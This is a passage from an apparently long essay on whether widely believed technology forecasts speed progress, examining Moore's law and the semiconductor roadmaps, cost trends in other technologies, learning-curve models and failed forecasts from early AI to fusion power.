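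Setting a target date doesn't help if the tools can't be ready by then. Suppose a two-year cycle is physically impossible, and any firm that attempts it loses $2 billion. A three-year cycle is then the only equilibrium, regardless of the roadmap's target.

The result also depends on how much a firm earns if it goes ahead alone. Suppose it earns $4 billion, because nobody else can sell chips as good. Each firm then earns more on a two-year cycle whatever the other does, so both will adopt it even if the roadmap has a three-year cycle.

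### The faster pace of the 1990s

The industry sped up soon after roadmapping began. Flamm reports that a new generation had typically taken three years. In 1992 SEMATECH adopted a plan that emphasized shortening that interval. The 1994 roadmap was still based on three years, but the 250-nanometre generation arrived a year ahead of its schedule. The 1997 edition then set a two-year interval for the next generation.

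The following table compares the 1994 forecast for memory chips with the dates that Kyu gives for leading processors.

| Feature size | Forecast in 1994 | Leading processors |
|---|---|---|
| 350 nanometres | 1995 | March 1995 |
| 250 nanometres | 1998 | January 1998 |
| 180 nanometres | 2001 | October 1999 |
| 130 nanometres | 2004 | July 2001 |
| 100 nanometres (90 in practice) | 2007 | May 2004 |
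| 70 nanometres (65 in practice) | 2010 | January 2006 |

By 2006, the industry was about four years ahead of the forecast it had published twelve years earlier.

The faster pace made a large difference to costs. Under Flamm's assumptions about chip design and the cost of processing silicon, the cost of a component falls by about 30% a year with a three-year cycle and 41% a year with a two-year cycle. After ten years, a component would cost about 1/33 of its original cost on the slower cycle and about 1/190 on the faster one.

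Flamm suggests that the roadmap might have helped by coordinating suppliers' work. Or, just by announcing new targets, a large group of chip makers might have convinced suppliers that the pace was about to quicken, and so caused it to quicken. He thinks it may be impossible to tell how much either contributed. He also offers a rival explanation, that American companies had reason to hurry regardless of any roadmap because Korean companies had become major producers and Taiwanese ones were growing fast.

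The order of events suggests that the goal mattered more than the published forecast. SEMATECH decided in 1992 to aim for a faster pace. The 1994 roadmap still forecast a three-year cycle, and the forecast changed only after a generation had arrived early. The 1999 edition called for a return to a longer cycle, but companies ignored it and introduced the 130-nanometre generation two years after the previous one. Flamm worried that competitors who jointly negotiate technical targets might one day collude to slow progress, but in this case the slower published schedule did not hold companies back.

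According to Moore, once the industry fully recognized the three-year pace, companies began moving to a two-year pace to get ahead of competitors. This resembles the game in which a player gains by going ahead alone. He called it a strong example of how awareness of such trends has driven the industry. If he is right, the three-year forecast failed because companies believed it and tried to beat it. It was unusual for a self-defeating forecast because the technology came sooner than predicted rather than later.

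Companies in a race like this probably go about as fast as they can afford to, and changing the published date would make little difference. But they may have been able to race only because the roadmap helped their suppliers prepare. The roadmap and SEMATECH brought the 130-nanometre generation forward by three years, from 2004 to 2001, if they caused all of the faster cycle, and not at all if competition would have had the same effect without them. Flamm's evidence is compatible with either figure.

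A later change to the schedule for memory chips seems to have had no effect. The table uses figures collected by Kyu to show the memory cell size that successive roadmaps projected for 2017.

| Edition | Cell size given for 2017, in square nanometres |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 2,500 |
| 2005 | 2,400 |
| 2007 | 2,400 |
| 2009 | 1,300 |
| 2011 | 1,300 |
| 2013 | 1,600 |
| 2017 | 2,650 |

In 2009, the experts moved the forecast date for cells of 1,300 square nanometres about two and a half years earlier. But in 2017, cells were roughly the size forecast in the 2003 edition. The more ambitious dates seem to have had little effect, so the response slope in this case looks close to zero. The test is imperfect, because the experts had technical reasons for changing the dates and manufacturers may not have believed the new ones.

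### Prophecy, promise or management tool

Many writers call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they disagree about how the prophecy works. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that steady technical trends in general persist partly because people believe they will and invest money and effort accordingly. He also complained that economists and sociologists had studied the effects of Moore's law but published almost nothing on its causes.

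Harro van Lente and Arie Rip (1998) described how a promise can acquire this kind of force. Engineers promise a result to attract support. If enough people accept the promise, it becomes a requirement for the engineers because others have begun to rely on it. A toolmaker whose customers have all read the roadmap is in this position, and nobody has to hold a false belief for this to happen.

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody compares two views. David Brock, another historian, likens Moore's law to an act of Congress, because the industry's leading institutions in effect agreed to maintain it. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, thinks the trend lies in the materials themselves, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps little to slow it down. Mody's own view is closer to Brock's. He thinks even chief executives feel they have to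 follow the law, because they believe their competitors and suppliers have to follow it too.

In Lécuyer's account, Moore and his successors were more clearly in charge. He argues that they managed the roadmaps skilfully, and that this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. However, Intel was very good at keeping up, so it might have benefited just as much from a fast pace it had no part in setting.

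Schaller interviewed Moore, Mead and others, and reached no firm conclusion about causes. He raised the possibility that software creates demand for faster chips. Microsoft's word processor grew from 27,000 lines of code in its first version to about 2 million by the mid-1990s. If programmers write for faster computers than most people own, their customers will need the next chip, and chip makers can count on selling it. Schaller thought this idea was still far from proved or disproved.

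Moore said in 1996 that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that companies that progressed more slowly than it predicted would fall behind. He was very well placed to know how companies made decisions, but he had no special knowledge of how fast the industry would have advanced without the law.

### A law with several versions

Moore's law has a reputation for accuracy partly because its definition has changed. Moore first predicted a doubling every year, then every two years, and the press later settled on 18 months. Even Schaller, in his history of the law, wrongly attributes the 18 months to Moore's 1975 talk. Over twenty years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by about a million, doubling every 18 months by about ten thousand, and doubling every two years by about a thousand, so a very wide range of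 outcomes would have seemed to confirm one version or another.

Moore also chose which chips to plot on his graphs. His 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968, and he explained in 1979 that it was hard to find products from those years near the limit of what was possible. The smooth curve therefore shows the best that factories could do, and for several years the industry's products fell short of it.

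In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi argued that no single exponential curve fits the history of chips. Kurzweil replied that the cost of computing had been falling exponentially for a century. Flamm's estimates show that the price of memory chips, at least, fell at very different rates over time. Adjusted for quality, it fell by about 40% a year from 1975 to 1985, 20% a year from 1985 to 1994 and 64% a year from late 1995 to late 1998. He thinks much of the last decline had temporary causes, such as unusually intense competition.

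These objections make the law's supposed accuracy poor evidence that it influenced anything. They weaken the claim that shared dates helped companies coordinate less, because a toolmaker only needs a date for the next generation that its customers also believe, not a formula that holds for forty years. The roadmaps provided such a date.

Schaller found that experts had repeatedly predicted the end of Moore's law, usually within about ten or fifteen years. A 1982 history of the industry reported that nobody expected the law to hold for much longer. In 1995, one analyst forecast that making transistors smaller would stop being worthwhile between 2003 and 2005. If progress had depended on belief in the distant future, this pessimism should have slowed the industry down. Moore wrote that he could always see how to achieve the next two or three generations but no further, so confidence about the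 next several years seems to have been enough.

### The end of the shared schedule

The schedule slipped despite the belief in it. A leading factory cost about $14 billion by 2015, according to Kyu, and the cost had been doubling about every four years. Many companies stopped trying to make the smallest components. Intel, which had done much to promote the law, planned its 10-nanometre generation for about 2016 but didn't reach volume production until 2019.

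The most powerful chip makers set a date for moving to larger wafers, but the industry never made the move. In 2006, Moore expected the next wafers to be 450 millimetres across, up from 300. Two years later, Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC announced that they were aiming for trial production in 2012. Toolmakers would have had to redesign almost every machine, while much of the benefit would have gone to the largest chip makers. The three companies bought shares in ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, and helped pay for its research, but ASML suspended its work on the larger size in 2013. A published date can help suppliers coordinate when they would gain from moving together, but it doesn't give them a reason to make an investment they expect to lose money on.

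The international roadmap ended with the 2015 edition, published in 2016. Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, is sponsored by IEEE, a professional body for engineers, and covers whole computing systems as well as chips. The new roadmap's first report, in 2017, put the red brick wall for memory cells only four years away, compared with twelve in the 2001 roadmap.

The successor seems to have much less influence over timing. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the main companies still competing to make the most advanced processors, and each announces its own dates. In April 2025, for example, TSMC said it would begin production of its A14 generation in 2028. With so few leading customers, a toolmaker can ask them directly what they will need.

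Wally Rhines, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, thinks the industry would have made this progress without Moore's law. According to van Gerven, Rhines attributes it to the learning curve, by which costs fall as manufacturers gain experience. He found that, since vacuum tubes, the cost of an electronic switch had fallen by a steady percentage each time total output doubled. But the learning curve doesn't show when each improvement would have come, because output depends on how many factories people think are worth building. If a forecast persuades companies to build sooner, they will gain experience sooner.

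There is good evidence that companies used shared dates to decide when to have tools and products ready, but only weak evidence about how much later the same chips would have arrived without those dates. Each generation gave chip makers better products to sell, so most generations would probably have come anyway, perhaps with longer delays when one missing tool held up the rest. To measure those delays, a historian would need to study leading chip makers that worked without the schedule. Japanese and Korean companies don't provide that comparison. They did not help write the roadmap until 1998, but they could read the American editions and were competing with the companies that wrote them.

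## Technologies that improved without a public target

Every leading chip maker knew about Moore's law, but engineers in other industries improved their products without a famous forecast to guide them. If the costs of disk drives, DNA sequencing and polystyrene fell steadily for decades with little attention from outside those industries, then steady progress doesn't require a well-known forecast, though one might still make progress faster.

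### Four technologies before the chip

The best-known version of this argument is a short passage in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which answers critics who called Moore's law "nothing more than a self-fulfilling prophecy". Kurzweil agrees that people in the industry anticipate where they will need to be by a certain time and organize their research accordingly, and he calls the roadmap a good example of this. But he argues that exponential trends extend far beyond Moore's law to nearly every technology that handles information, including many in which nobody had noticed or announced that progress was accelerating.

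Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of 49 famous twentieth-century computing machines, showing how much computing each delivered per $1,000 at constant prices. Designers used four technologies before the integrated circuit: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors. Performance per dollar grew exponentially throughout. It took about three years to double at the start of the century, two in the middle and one by the time he was writing. Moore published his first prediction in 1965, so belief in it can't explain the growth before then. Kurzweil had given Tuomi the same answer in 2003.

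The argument about dates is strong, but the curve may be less smooth than it looks. In a 2007 paper, the economist William Nordhaus measured progress in computing since the nineteenth century. He found that performance had risen to between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times that of calculation by hand, depending on the standard used. He also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, with much faster progress afterwards. The break came about twenty years before Moore's article, so Moore's law didn't cause it. A plausible cause is that governments began paying for machines to calculate the paths of shells, break codes and design nuclear weapons. If so, the pace of progress in computing already depended on how much people were willing to spend.

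Kurzweil expected Moore's law to reach its limits before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to take over. Manufacturers now stack some chips vertically, but they still make them from silicon. A new technology had arrived in time four times before, but that was not enough to show when the next one would arrive.

### Trends that nobody had announced

Kevin Kelly extended the argument beyond computing in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. Magnetic storage began improving exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's article. Nobody called the trend Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder, the chief technical officer of the disk maker Seagate, until about fifty years after it began. The biophysicist Rob Carlson told Kelly that when he first published curves showing the falling cost of DNA sequencing, reviewers said they knew of no evidence for an exponential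 fall. Carlson said the trend had continued even when people didn't believe in it.

Carlson thought the fall in sequencing costs was not a by-product of cheaper chips, because most of the savings came from new methods, cheaper chemicals and running many reactions at once. Kryder also saw no direct relationship between disks and chips, because their physics and manufacture differ.

For a larger comparison, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assembled cost records for 66 technologies. They described steady improvement with the formula

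p = p₀ × e^(μt),

where p₀ is the starting cost, t is the number of years since then, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. The table converts some of their rates into percentages and halving times.

| Technology | μ | Change in cost per year | Years for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | −57% | 0.8 |
| Hard disk drives | −0.58 | −44% | 1.2 |
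| Transistors | −0.50 | −39% | 1.4 |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | −10% | 7 |
| Polystyrene | −0.06 | −6% | 12 |
| Beer (Japan) | −0.03 | −3% | 23 |
| Nuclear electricity | +0.13 | +14% | never |

Transistors had the most famous forecast in technology, but they improved more slowly than disks or DNA sequencing.

Kelly argued that if belief were enough, investors would have made solar cells improve as fast as chips. He wrongly thought that solar cells were not improving exponentially. Farmer and Lafond report that the price of solar panels, adjusted for inflation, fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, and by about 10% a year from 1980. But Kelly's argument only requires solar panels to have improved much more slowly than chips even though many people wanted them to improve faster. The US Department of Energy even set public targets for the cost of solar electricity. Nuclear power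 is harder to explain if optimism sets the pace of improvement, because for several decades American forecasts put its cost at about a third of what it turned out to be.

A sceptic can object that people mostly keep records of technologies that succeed. Farmer and Lafond used whatever data they could find, and dropped 13 of the 66 technologies, including petrol, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, because their improvement was not statistically significant. About three-quarters of the remaining 53 were chemicals and metals, and the chemical data came from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. The firm was advising clients to expect costs to fall as output grew, so it had a reason to favour examples that fitted this advice. The sample therefore can't show how common steady improvement is, but a few clear cases are enough to show that it doesn't require a public law predicting it.

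The trends were regular enough for Farmer and Lafond to forecast costs from past costs alone, with no information about what anyone believed. They tested this by pretending to be at various dates in the past. By their formula, the typical error in the logarithm of cost is roughly

K × √(τ + τ²/m),

where τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, m is the number of years of past data, and K is the size of a typical year's random shock. For a technology improving by 10% a year, K is about 0.1. A forecast ten years ahead, based on thirty years of data, will then typically miss the cost by about 40%, or miss the date at which the technology reaches a given cost by about three and a half years. So a change in belief could have moved the date by two or three years without standing out from the ordinary noise.

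### The Air Force's speed curve

Kelly's essay opens with a forecast that seemed to come true without anyone trying to fulfil it. In 1953, the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speeds of the fastest aircraft since the Wright brothers. New planes took decades to design and deliver, and the Air Force wanted to know which kinds to fund. Kelly quotes the writer Damien Broderick, who says the curve predicted machines that could reach orbital speed within four years and the Moon soon after. Nobody yet knew how to build them, and Kelly adds that even the most optimistic visionaries expected no Moon landing before 2000. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and Americans walked on the Moon in 1969.

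The success of the forecast depends on which vehicles somebody decided to plot, because aircraft records alone don't produce that date. Kelly gives the Wrights' speed as 6.8 km/h in 1903 and 60 km/h two years later, and the record at the end of 1953 as 1,215 km/h. Reaching orbit takes about 28,000 km/h. If speeds had kept growing at their average rate since 1903, aircraft would have reached orbital speed in about 1983. The average rate since 1905 gives 2003. Including the German V-2 rocket, which reached about 5,700 km/h in 1944, gives a date in the middle or late 1950s.

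The experts also had more foresight than Kelly suggests. In 1952, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun told readers of the American magazine *Collier's* that the Earth could have an artificial satellite within ten or fifteen years.

An American graph can hardly have caused a Soviet launch, so the Air Force's forecast was probably one of Biggs's inductively derived prophecies. But spaceflight did have public targets. In 1955, the American and Soviet governments both announced that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme running from July 1957 to the end of 1958. Soviet engineers then set aside a more elaborate satellite and hurried a simple one into orbit to be first. In a 1961 speech, President Kennedy set the end of the 1960s as the deadline for the Moon landing. Both countries wanted long-range missiles anyway, and these could also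 launch satellites, so the public goal may have brought Sputnik forward by only a year or so. A public goal probably mattered much more for the Moon landing, which had little military use.

The trend in aircraft speed had held for half a century, but it soon ended. A jet aircraft set the current record of about 3,530 km/h in 1976, and airline passengers have flown more slowly since Concorde retired in 2003. Kelly thinks exponential progress mostly comes from making things smaller, because tiny devices need little energy. Flying faster takes more energy, and kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. The speed curve did not account for fuel costs.

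### Improvement with time and improvement with output

In Farmer and Lafond's formula, cost depends only on the date. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, point out that this makes progress inexorable, since nothing that people do, including research, can change its pace. People's decisions do matter in an older formula, which describes the learning curve that Wally Rhines credited with the progress in chips. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 for the cost of making aircraft. Wright's law is

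p = p₁ × x^(−w),

where x is the total made so far, p₁ is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how quickly costs fall with experience. If w is 0.32, each doubling of the total cuts the cost by 20%, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.80.

Wright considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes. Others have since applied his law far more widely. The cost of Ford's Model T followed the law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

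Which formula is right affects whether belief matters, because people can choose to speed up production but not the passage of time. Suppose a solar panel costs $1 a watt and would be cheap enough to use almost everywhere at 41 cents. If total output doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, reaching 41 cents takes four doublings, or 12 years. Now suppose a forecast of cheap solar power persuades companies to build factories sooner, so that total output doubles every two years. The panel would then reach 41 cents in eight years under Wright's law, but would still take 12 under the formula that depends only on time.

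Nagy and colleagues tested both formulas, and several others, on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but the time formula was nearly as accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one formula overestimated a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the two formulas might agree. If total output grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law makes cost fall exponentially too, with μ = −w × g. In the solar example, g is 0.23 before the forecast, so μ is −0.32 × 0.23, or about −0.074, and cost falls by about 7% a year. Either formula fits the record perfectly. Nagy and colleagues found that output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so their data couldn't show which formula was right.

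Lower costs may also increase output, rather than the reverse. When something gets cheaper, people buy more of it, so if its cost falls for an unrelated reason, output will rise and the fall will look like the result of experience. The economist Peter Thompson simulated a market in which cost depended only on time and chance, and he still found an effect of experience using standard statistical methods.

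### Production for the Second World War

A researcher can tell the two formulas apart only if output rises for reasons unrelated to price and then falls again. This happened in American industry during the Second World War. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses records from that period because the government ordered weapons according to what the armed forces needed, largely regardless of price. Ford, for example, was making 400 M-20 armoured cars a month by September 1943 and far fewer by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling, so the savings can't have come simply from a high rate of production.

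The researchers then estimated how much of the fall in cost came from experience with a particular product and how much came with the passage of time. The second part includes improvements that didn't depend on how many units a factory had made, such as better tools and ideas borrowed from other industries.

| Wartime records | Fall in cost for each doubling of experience | Share of the total fall due to time |
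|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles (152 monthly series) | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Price indices for government contracts | 7% | 54% |

The published version of the paper, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes the contributions of experience and time as roughly similar. If the split were equal for the solar panel, doubling output every two years instead of every three would bring the date forward by 2.4 years, not four. If the forecast made output grow only a tenth faster, the date would come about seven months sooner.

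The evidence that experience mattered is weakest for contract prices, where the effect disappears if each category has its own time trend. Experience also mattered much more for some products than for others. The study has no monthly figures for research spending on each product. Wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs, whereas much of the progress in chips and solar panels came from new ones. Still, this is much better evidence than a peacetime curve, because the government's orders didn't depend on falling prices.

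Forecasts may also have influenced wartime production. Wright was in charge of American aircraft production and is said to have used his law to predict costs. If officials relied on such predictions when they negotiated contracts, manufacturers had a cost target to meet. But ministers and generals didn't have to believe in a law of progress to order another ten thousand trucks, and the orders alone were enough for manufacturers to start learning.

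### Who pays for a steady trend

A company with growing sales can use some of the income to pay for the next improvement. Some technologies improve before there are any sales. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 whose cost and performance improved significantly while nobody was producing them commercially. Researchers achieved this through deliberate research and development, by creating new materials, changing processes and making features smaller. Funk later credited most of the rapid improvement to new materials, in Issues in Science and Technology's *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*

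These cases are evidence against the idea that a technology improves only as factories gain experience. They are weaker evidence that belief is unnecessary, because without sales, the money had to come from people who expected an eventual product or valued the research for its own sake.

Chips sold extremely well, but even they needed increasing research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated how many researchers it took to keep the density of components doubling about every two years, by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. In 2014, it took more than 18 times as many as in 1971.

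A rough calculation shows how much the extra researchers may have mattered. Suppose each doubling gets harder only because chips are already denser. If companies had kept research at its 1971 level, they would have achieved about ten doublings by 2014 instead of about 21, and chips in 2014 would have been about as dense as real chips were in the early 1990s. This is not an estimate of how much Moore's law contributed, because growing sales would have paid for some growth in research anyway. But each time a company raised its research budget, somebody had to expect a return.

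Those expectations could be private and short-term. Kryder told Kelly that many technologies get twice as good every year or two because designing, testing and marketing an improved product takes about that long. Almost any engineer can deliver a factor of two, he said, but a factor of five or ten is very hard. Kurzweil has similarly remarked that engineers aim to multiply performance, for example by doubling a machine's speed, rather than to add a fixed amount. If a company meets such a goal with each new product, its products will improve exponentially, even if none of its managers thinks beyond the next one.

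A technological trend can depend on people's targets even if no one has published a law predicting it. Kurzweil's examples show that the trend didn't need a published forecast, but they don't show that it would have continued if engineers and their employers had stopped expecting the next product to be better.

Private targets aren't sufficient either, because a goal of doubling is useful only where many doublings are physically possible. Car makers also employ engineers and bring out new models every few years, but as Kelly notes, fuel economy has not improved exponentially.

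### Changing the rate

The history of disk drives suggests that a private target can affect how fast a technology improves. According to The Technium, IBM improved storage density by about 25% a year from 1956 until around 1990. IBM owned the patents, and this pace let it keep its profits high. During the 1980s, smaller competitors began improving their disks much faster. In 1990, IBM ordered its engineers to improve density by 60% a year. Its competitors sped up in response, IBM spent still more on research, and by the late 1990s density was more than doubling every year.

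A sixteenfold improvement in density takes over 12 years at 25% a year, about six at 60%, and four if density doubles annually. So the old 25% pace may have delayed better disks by six years or more. But IBM raised its target only after rivals had started to overtake it, and competition might have forced the same change without an announced target. The same doubt applies to the chip makers' move to a two-year cycle in the 1990s.

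Regulation can also change the rate. Larry Roberts, the main architect of the early internet, calculated that the cost of long-distance data transmission halved every 79 months until about 1993. After the United States deregulated the industry and engineers found ways to send more signals through the optical fibres already in the ground, the cost halved every 12 months.

DNA sequencing had a public target by the time its cost was falling fastest. In 2004, the US National Institutes of Health began funding work towards sequencing a human genome for $1,000, which it hoped to achieve in about ten years. The cost started to fall much more steeply around 2008, when laboratories adopted a new generation of machines. The funding may have helped, but the companies that made some of those machines had started work before 2004.

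In each of these cases the technology was already improving, and the speed of improvement changed. For chips too, it remains unclear how much of the speed came from Moore's law being a public target. A thousandfold increase in components takes about 20 years if the number doubles every two years, and about 30 if it doubles every three. If shared belief in Moore's law accounted for a third of that difference, it brought the thousandfold chip forward by about three years. Comparing chips with disks, DNA or beer can't show whether a third is the right figure, because these technologies would have improved at different rates even if everybody had believed in them all equally.

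## Forecasts that were widely believed and did not come true

Disk drives and DNA sequencing improved for decades without a famous forecast. Some other technologies had famous forecasts that people with a lot of money believed, and still didn't arrive when expected. These cases show that belief, however strong, can't bring about just any technology on schedule. Belief may still have sped these technologies up, since a machine that arrives ten years late might have been thirty years late if nobody had believed in it. Judging whether it did requires knowing how much effort the forecast produced and what stopped that effort from succeeding.

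### Early artificial intelligence

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Neither happened in that time. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. During the 1960s, the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), gave MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon millions of dollars for this work with few conditions.

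Simon's predictions more or less came true, about thirty years late. In 1996 a computer program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

More money in the 1960s probably wouldn't have made much difference to computer chess. A program that considers 30 possible moves at each turn has to examine 729 million sequences to look six moves ahead. Researchers called this rapid growth the combinatorial explosion. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further, and at the pace of Moore's law a thousandfold improvement takes about twenty years. Researchers found ways to skip unpromising moves, but Deep Blue still needed special chips that examined about 200 million positions a second, and nobody could have made those in 1967 at any price.

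Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review artificial intelligence research. Lighthill (1973), in the *Lighthill Report*, supported research on automation and on computer models of the brain, but attacked the work meant to connect the two, including general-purpose robots. He also wrote that programs that prove theorems had fallen short of hopes because of the combinatorial explosion. John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, noted in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. McCarthy later added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning.

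After the report, British AI research continued in only a few universities, according to Wikipedia's *AI winter*. The cuts may have had causes other than the missed predictions. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the Council had steered Lighthill's apparently independent review from an early stage. Lighthill also believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. At Edinburgh, the main centre, other departments resented the AI group, which had plenty of talent and publicity and did little teaching. American funding fell in the early 1970s too, partly because a 1969 law, the Mansfield Amendment, barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct military purpose.

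### Japan's Fifth Generation

British AI research regained its funding because of another forecast that failed. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build what it called fifth-generation computers. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* describes the technical goal as a new kind of computer designed to work with knowledge. The planners hoped people could tell such a machine what they wanted in ordinary language. They used logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them, and they designed machines with many processors to do this quickly.

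Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). It produced working parallel computers, but they could not do what the public had expected. The ministry gave the software away, and Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* reports that hardly anybody wanted it. In a New York Times caption reproduced by San José State University, Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, said that people had first criticized it for being too reckless and then for failing "to achieve such grand goals".

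Writing out enough rules to capture everyday knowledge was extremely difficult. Meanwhile, ordinary microprocessors kept improving, so companies had little reason to buy unusual machines that ran unusual software. Moore's law, a trend that people believed in, thus helped make another forecast fail. Japan also seems never to have spent very much on the project. Wikipedia's *Fifth Generation Computer* puts the project's annual spending at less than 1% of the research budget of the electronics and communications equipment industry.

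Treleaven was much more positive in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. He thought the most valuable part of the project was the plan itself, because Japan had gathered its leading experts, built a consensus about the future and distributed the result to industry. The chip roadmaps did something similar, but the chip makers already had products whose next versions they could sell.

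Foreign governments took the Japanese forecast seriously. In 1983 Britain started the Alvey programme, with £350 million for computing research, including AI. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, but Agar describes an October 1982 report in which Needham and a colleague recommended a "significant upgrading" of AI at Edinburgh. In the United States, DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. Its aims included a self-driving vehicle and a computerized assistant for fighter pilots.

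It is less certain how much of this money was a response to Japan. DARPA's managers had their own reasons for wanting the programme, and Japan gave them a good argument to use in Congress. The money paid for useful research on chips and parallel computing. It also paid for part of the work at Carnegie Mellon in which a neural network, a program that learns from examples, steered a van in 1989. It did not produce machines that reasoned like people. So the Japanese forecast may have slightly sped up the development of some later technology, but not the technology it described.

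### The German atomic bomb

A false forecast about a rival had a much larger effect during the Second World War. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with help from the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that fission might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized in Czechoslovakia. In June 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due.

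The German army concluded early in 1942 that an atomic bomb would take too long to affect the war, and gave up control of most of the research. The United States went on to spend about $2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at the peak. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

Fear of a German bomb explains the start of the American project better than its completion. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon after he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. By then the factories existed, the work was close to success, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

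Scientists in several countries understood fission, so somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually. But it's hard to see a government spending $2 billion on one in the middle of a war without some fear that an enemy would build it first. Perhaps the false belief that Germany was close to a bomb brought the weapon forward by five years, though nobody can measure this. The German army's pessimism about building a bomb may have been partly self-fulfilling, since it kept the German programme small. Germany also had fewer resources and was under heavy bombing, so optimism alone probably wouldn't have produced a bomb.

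### Nuclear fusion and the money it was promised

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. On Earth this requires fuel at around 100 million degrees. The United States has paid for fusion research since 1951. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) recalls from sixty years in the field that a reactor was predicted to be 10 years away when the programmes were 10 years old, and 20 years away when they were 20 years old, so the predicted date moved back 20 years in a decade.

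Most of the dates physicists predicted for fusion power depended on funding, though the usual conclusion is that the physicists were hopelessly optimistic. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from ERDA, then the American government's energy research agency, offered five plans, and the date for a demonstration power plant depended on which one the government chose.

| Plan | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
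|---|---|---|
| Level of effort research | Perhaps never | Not given |
| Moderately expanding | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Like Goertzel's forecast of ten years to the singularity, these forecasts were conditional, but they stated in advance how much money was needed, so we can check whether anyone supplied it. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) lists what Congress appropriated each year. The next table converts those figures to 1978 dollars and compares them with two of the plans.

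| Year | Moderate plan | Aggressive plan | Actual funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $303 million | $410 million | $325 million |
| 1982 | $403 million | $755 million | $322 million |
| 1986 | $506 million | $794 million | $231 million |
| 1990 | $613 million | $746 million | $173 million |

The aggressive plan called for $15.5 billion from 1978 to 1998, when its demonstration plant was due. Fusion received about $4.5 billion in that period, so the plan was never tried and can't be said to have failed.

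Congress seems to have believed in fusion without being willing to pay for it. In 1980 it passed an act that set 2000 as the date for a demonstration plant. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes the plan as a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort and says that the government never implemented it. Stephen Dean had led the planning in 1976, so he has some interest in blaming the budget, but the record supports what he says about funding. The energy crisis was ending, and the U.S. Department of Energy (1985) cited changed energy and economic circumstances when it revised its priorities. Members of Congress could still believe that fusion would work but no longer think that the country needed it soon.

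### What the money would have bought

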